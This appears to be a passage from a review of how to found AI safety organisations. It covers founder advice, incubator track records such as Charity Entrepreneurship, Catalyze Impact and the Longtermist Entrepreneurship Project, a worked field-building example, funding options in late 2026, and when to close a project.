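Other ideas recur. Hazell proposed an independent monitor of AI companies' safety practices, with regular scorecards, although a website called AI Lab Watch was already doing similar work. Muehlhauser still wanted a credible scorecard in May 2026. A month later, Chen asked for a more up-to-date version of AI Lab Watch to help people choose employers. Repeated requests from people close to funders are good evidence of demand. They also suggest the work is hard to keep up, since the companies change their policies often.

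Rethink Priorities proposed independent reviews of past AI safety grants in 2023, and Chen was still asking for public evaluations of AI safety nonprofits in 2026. Rethink Priorities had already identified a likely obstacle, that people good enough to evaluate grants might do more good by making them.

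## From an idea to a working organisation

80,000 Hours says that people who want to found an organisation but don't yet have an idea for one should normally get a job in the problem area first. Ideally, this would be a generalist job in a small organisation that is growing fast and performing well, because it teaches them how to run a similar one. Other options include an organisation-building role at a tech startup, or research or policy work that gives a wide view of the problem. People with enough flexibility could take three to twelve months off to learn and test ideas.

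Working in the area is also the usual way to gain an "edge", which means knowing something that others don't or caring about the idea much more than they do. Founders need an edge because, although doing good is less competitive than making money, someone has often already taken the obvious ideas. Caring matters because an organisation probably needs five to ten years to get off the ground, and in that time most startups lose key people, miss fundraising targets and see major projects fail.

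Once someone has an idea, the procedure is a loop:

1. Pick one very small and simple version of the idea.
2. Choose a key uncertainty about it, such as whether funders or potential staff are interested.
3. Work out the least evidence that would justify the next amount of funding, and design a test that could produce it.
4. Run the test alongside a job, or full-time for a few months.
5. If it works, raise the money and repeat at the next scale.

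### An example from field-building

One of Rethink Priorities' favourite ideas was to help experienced AI researchers move into safety. Suppose a manager at a research fellowship keeps meeting machine learning engineers who ask about safety work but then stay in their old jobs. Meeting them gives her an edge in starting such a project. She could start small by finding ten of them a supervisor and a ready-made project to work on in the evenings for eight weeks.

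Her main uncertainty is whether they will move into safety jobs, so she records each person's plans at the start and checks six months later who has taken one. If four people have moved and only one had planned to, she has a case for funding a larger group. A group of ten is too small to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one, but it can show whether the idea is worth a second test.

Arkose tried something similar, holding one-to-one calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only about half gave feedback straight after the call, and feedback that early can't show what people went on to do.

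Arkose closed for lack of money after applying to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and getting little or no feedback. This shows a weakness in the third step, because a founder can't always find out what evidence would be enough. The manager in the example should ask funders what evidence they would need before she runs her test, and treat silence as a bad sign.

### What a founder needs

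Two of the eight requirements are about the project: a good enough idea, and donors or investors who will back it. The other six are about the founder:

- Enough motivation to keep going through serious setbacks
- Leadership potential, which may show at first only in persuading one or two people to support the idea
- Generalist skills, meaning the ability to do many tasks just well enough and save effort for the few that matter most
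- Knowledge of the area and connections in it
- Good judgement, because nonprofits often have no revenue to show them when they are working on the wrong thing
- The freedom and resilience to try something that may fail

If running an organisation comes to resemble managing AI workers, a founder will need less skill at each task and more judgement about which tasks to hand over and whether to trust the results. Some founders already plan this way. The incubator Catalyze Impact's first full programme included a company that Jacques Thibodeau founded to automate safety research. He expected AIs to make up more than 99% of its employees. He was still looking for $400,000, mainly to pay for three human co-founders.

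The evidence on experience comes from business. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied 2.7 million people who founded US companies between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one employee. The founders' mean age when they started was 41.9, or 45.0 for the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 companies. Success rates are more useful than these averages, which partly reflect how many middle-aged people start companies. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to achieve exceptional growth, and founders with experience in the same industry also succeeded much more often.

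80,000 Hours expects the same pattern in projects that aim to do good, but this is an assumption. The study measured the growth and sale of companies, and a charity can grow because donors like it, whether or not it helps anyone. Older founders may also benefit from savings and business contacts, which matter less when a grant funds the project. Management experience probably carries over better. Industry experience is harder to apply, because AI safety is a young field and few people have spent decades in it.

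The review also suggests that people can often gain the specialist knowledge and connections they need in about a year, if they make meeting people in the field their top priority. This is compatible with the study's finding if a year is the minimum for getting started and the study is about the odds of great success. An experienced manager who spends a year getting to know AI safety would then have better odds of great success than a new graduate who does the same, though both would meet the minimum.

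The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tested ways to help people start organisations that would benefit humanity's long-term future, set a higher standard. The people it most trusted with ambitious projects had two or three years' experience in both entrepreneurship and a relevant field. More than 250 people answered its surveys in 2020, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both. One reader objected that founders of successful effective altruist organisations often hadn't founded anything before. Another replied that Dropbox's founders could learn by trying because failure would have done little harm, whereas a failed project in AI or biosecurity might do a lot.

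### Can someone else supply the idea?

80,000 Hours recommends lists of other people's ideas, although it reports a common view in business that the best ideas turn up by chance and that founders rarely become obsessed with someone else's idea. It says this seems "somewhat less true in the nonprofit world", where it has seen people found organisations out of concern for a cause rather than for one particular programme. It also warns that people who decide to become founders and then look for an idea often settle for one that is reasonable but not amazing.

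Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator run by Ambitious Impact (AIM), is the best evidence for that answer. Its researchers have usually chosen the intervention, and it then gives founders training, a co-founder and a seed grant. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) reported that the incubator had helped start 23 charities in four years. It estimated that 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, 40% were in a steady state, and 20% had closed or might close.

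Several readers thought these figures were implausibly high. The incubator had made the estimates itself, in a post that also invited applications, and one reader asked whether it was judging charities by the same research that had led it to choose them. Joey Savoie replied for the incubator that outside evaluators were a better test, and that charities can succeed more easily than businesses because few charities compete on cost-effectiveness. Even if the true share of outstanding charities were half the estimate, people would still have built very good charities on ideas from others.

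Motivation can also come after the idea. Aaron Boddy hadn't thought much about shrimp before he co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project through the programme in 2021. According to AIM, the project now provides shrimp-stunning equipment to dozens of producers in nine countries.

Charity Entrepreneurship's ideas can be unusually complete. One of the charities in its *Announcing four new charities!* will train nurses to support skin-to-skin contact and breastfeeding for underweight newborns, practices that more than 20 randomised trials have tested. A new founder can take over an idea like that as a written plan, but AI safety has far fewer such plans.

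The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran into this problem in spring 2021. It picked 15 promising ideas from existing lists, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached 50 possible founders. Ninety per cent replied and about a quarter applied to lead a project, so plenty of people were willing to take on someone else's idea. But only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. With the others, the adviser lost enthusiasm, or the idea needed more development or more support than the project could offer.

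Its earlier fellowship gave ten people weekly coaching while they looked for their own ideas. They formed seven groups after one person dropped out, and five groups applied for funding. Three received offers, but only one was taking the money when the project reported its results. The third pilot, which advised existing startups, probably just sped up discussions the startups would have had anyway. The project closed in May 2021 after spending about $300,000. One of its founders had left for another job, another was going to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone.

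A smaller attempt went wrong for a similar reason. *Learning from matching co-founders for an AI alignment startup* (Gruban, 2022) describes how six people took up AI safety researcher Beth Barnes's idea for a company that would supply better human data for alignment research. They spent seven weeks matching co-founders through questionnaires, calls, joint exercises and a weekend in London. They settled on two, mainly because the two had worked together before, and all six rated the result as good. The team dropped the idea after about six weeks of interviews, mostly with researchers who would have been the company's customers. One participant thought the big mistake was matching founders before doing almost any of those interviews.

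Charity Entrepreneurship has met the same limit in animal welfare. Ambitious Impact (AIM) sees far fewer well-evidenced solutions there that nobody is already pursuing, so in its February 2027 round it will mostly give founders "frontier problems" and three funded months to explore solutions. It also suspects that ready-made plans put off some strong founders, who enjoy finding the solution themselves. In global health, AIM still prefers to supply the idea. For its September 2026 round, it accepted only applicants who didn't have their own idea for a global health organisation.

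Catalyze Impact's winter 2024/25 pilot included eleven organisations, and many of their projects grew out of the founders' earlier work. At least seven had only one founder. Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, both solo founders in the pilot, later began working together as Coordinal Research. Catalyze Impact reported that participants thought the programme had saved them about eleven months on average.

Money was harder to find. Of the three organisations that Catalyze highlighted, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 from its circle of donors, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. Luthien had sought $500,000 and Wiser Human $400,000. These early sums were also far below the target set before the pilot in Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, which was for at least 30% of the organisations to raise over $1 million each within a year.

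Rethink Priorities is harder to use as a test, because the service 80,000 Hours recommends to founders, its Special Projects Program, helps those who already have an idea. The program gives promising projects operational support and fiscal sponsorship, meaning that an existing charity receives and manages their grants.

| Programme | Source of ideas | Started | Funded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
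| Charity Entrepreneurship, to early 2023 | Mostly its researchers | 23 charities | $1.88m in launch grants, then over $22.5m from grantmakers | 20% closed or at risk |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, fellowship | Fellows | 7 groups | 3 offers, 1 accepted | Whole project closed in May 2021 |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, matchmaking | Existing lists | 1 of 15 ideas reached the assessment of founders | None reported | Whole project closed in May 2021 |
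| Gruban's group | Beth Barnes and an ideas competition | 1 founding pair | A travel grant | Idea dropped after about six weeks |
| Catalyze Impact, pilot | Mostly founders | 11 organisations | About $315,000 for 3 of them | Not reported |

The pattern suggests that founders can take over an idea when someone has already worked out the solution. In AI safety, a list is more likely to describe only a problem, and while founders search for a solution, they may develop the obsession that 80,000 Hours looks for.

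### Funders and programmes in late 2026

Several of the programmes in the review have changed or stopped. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the review suggests as a source of seed funding, is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and will mainly support AI safety and governance, and supporting work such as field-building. The new fund plans to make early, fast grants and to tolerate failure, so it could suit a small first test better than a large grantmaker would.

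AIM's Founding to Give programme is for founders who pledge half of what they earn from selling their companies. Baas and T.K. (2026) reported in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that two cohorts had produced 38 founders and 24 startups. AIM has no further round planned. It wants to concentrate on nonprofits and hopes someone else will run a version of the programme. In surveys before the programme, the median founder estimated about a 65–75% chance of founding something within three years without it, so the programme probably sped up more startups than it created.

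Charity Entrepreneurship is still running, but neither of its next two rounds is for AI. The first is only for animal charities, and the second, in late 2027, will cover health systems, livelihoods and economic growth.

For tools that reduce AI risks, 80,000 Hours suggests the Safe AI Fund, Catalyze Impact and the UK AI Security Institute. Around the start of 2026, the institute's grant programme was not taking applications, but ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, was taking them on a rolling basis. Catalyze invited expressions of interest in future programmes after its pilot, but founders should check that a round is open before planning around it.

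Founders of bigger projects can still approach Coefficient Giving directly. 80,000 Hours also mentions individual donors who can give $100,000 to a new project, but founders mostly meet them through the effective altruism community, which makes them harder for outsiders to reach. Manifund's software incubator, Surplus, is a newer option. In a reply to Baas and T.K., Austin Chen said it would offer $100,000 in seed funding and three months in San Francisco.

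### When to stop

80,000 Hours thinks a new organisation is probably doing reasonably well in its first couple of years if its finances are sound, it has had no clear disasters and it has attracted good people. After that, 80,000 Hours says, deciding whether to continue is a difficult judgement call. The early signs are mostly about survival, and a charity could show all of them without helping anyone.

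Sarah Eustis-Guthrie's podcast episode is the review's main resource on closing an organisation. She co-founded the Maternal Health Initiative, a family planning charity in Ghana, and shut it down when its programme turned out to do less good than she had expected. According to the episode's title, more founders should follow her lead. Arkose, by contrast, closed because it ran out of funding, though its staff still thought the right team could succeed with the same approach.

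Funding is an unreliable guide to when to stop. Donors may keep a weak charity going because they like its founders, or turn down a good one for lack of time. To avoid keeping a weak charity going, a founder can decide before each round of funding what result would make her close it. The manager in the field-building example might take thirty researchers in her second round and agree with her funder that she will stop if fewer than five have moved into safety work a year later. She should also keep enough money in reserve to pay her staff through their notice period.
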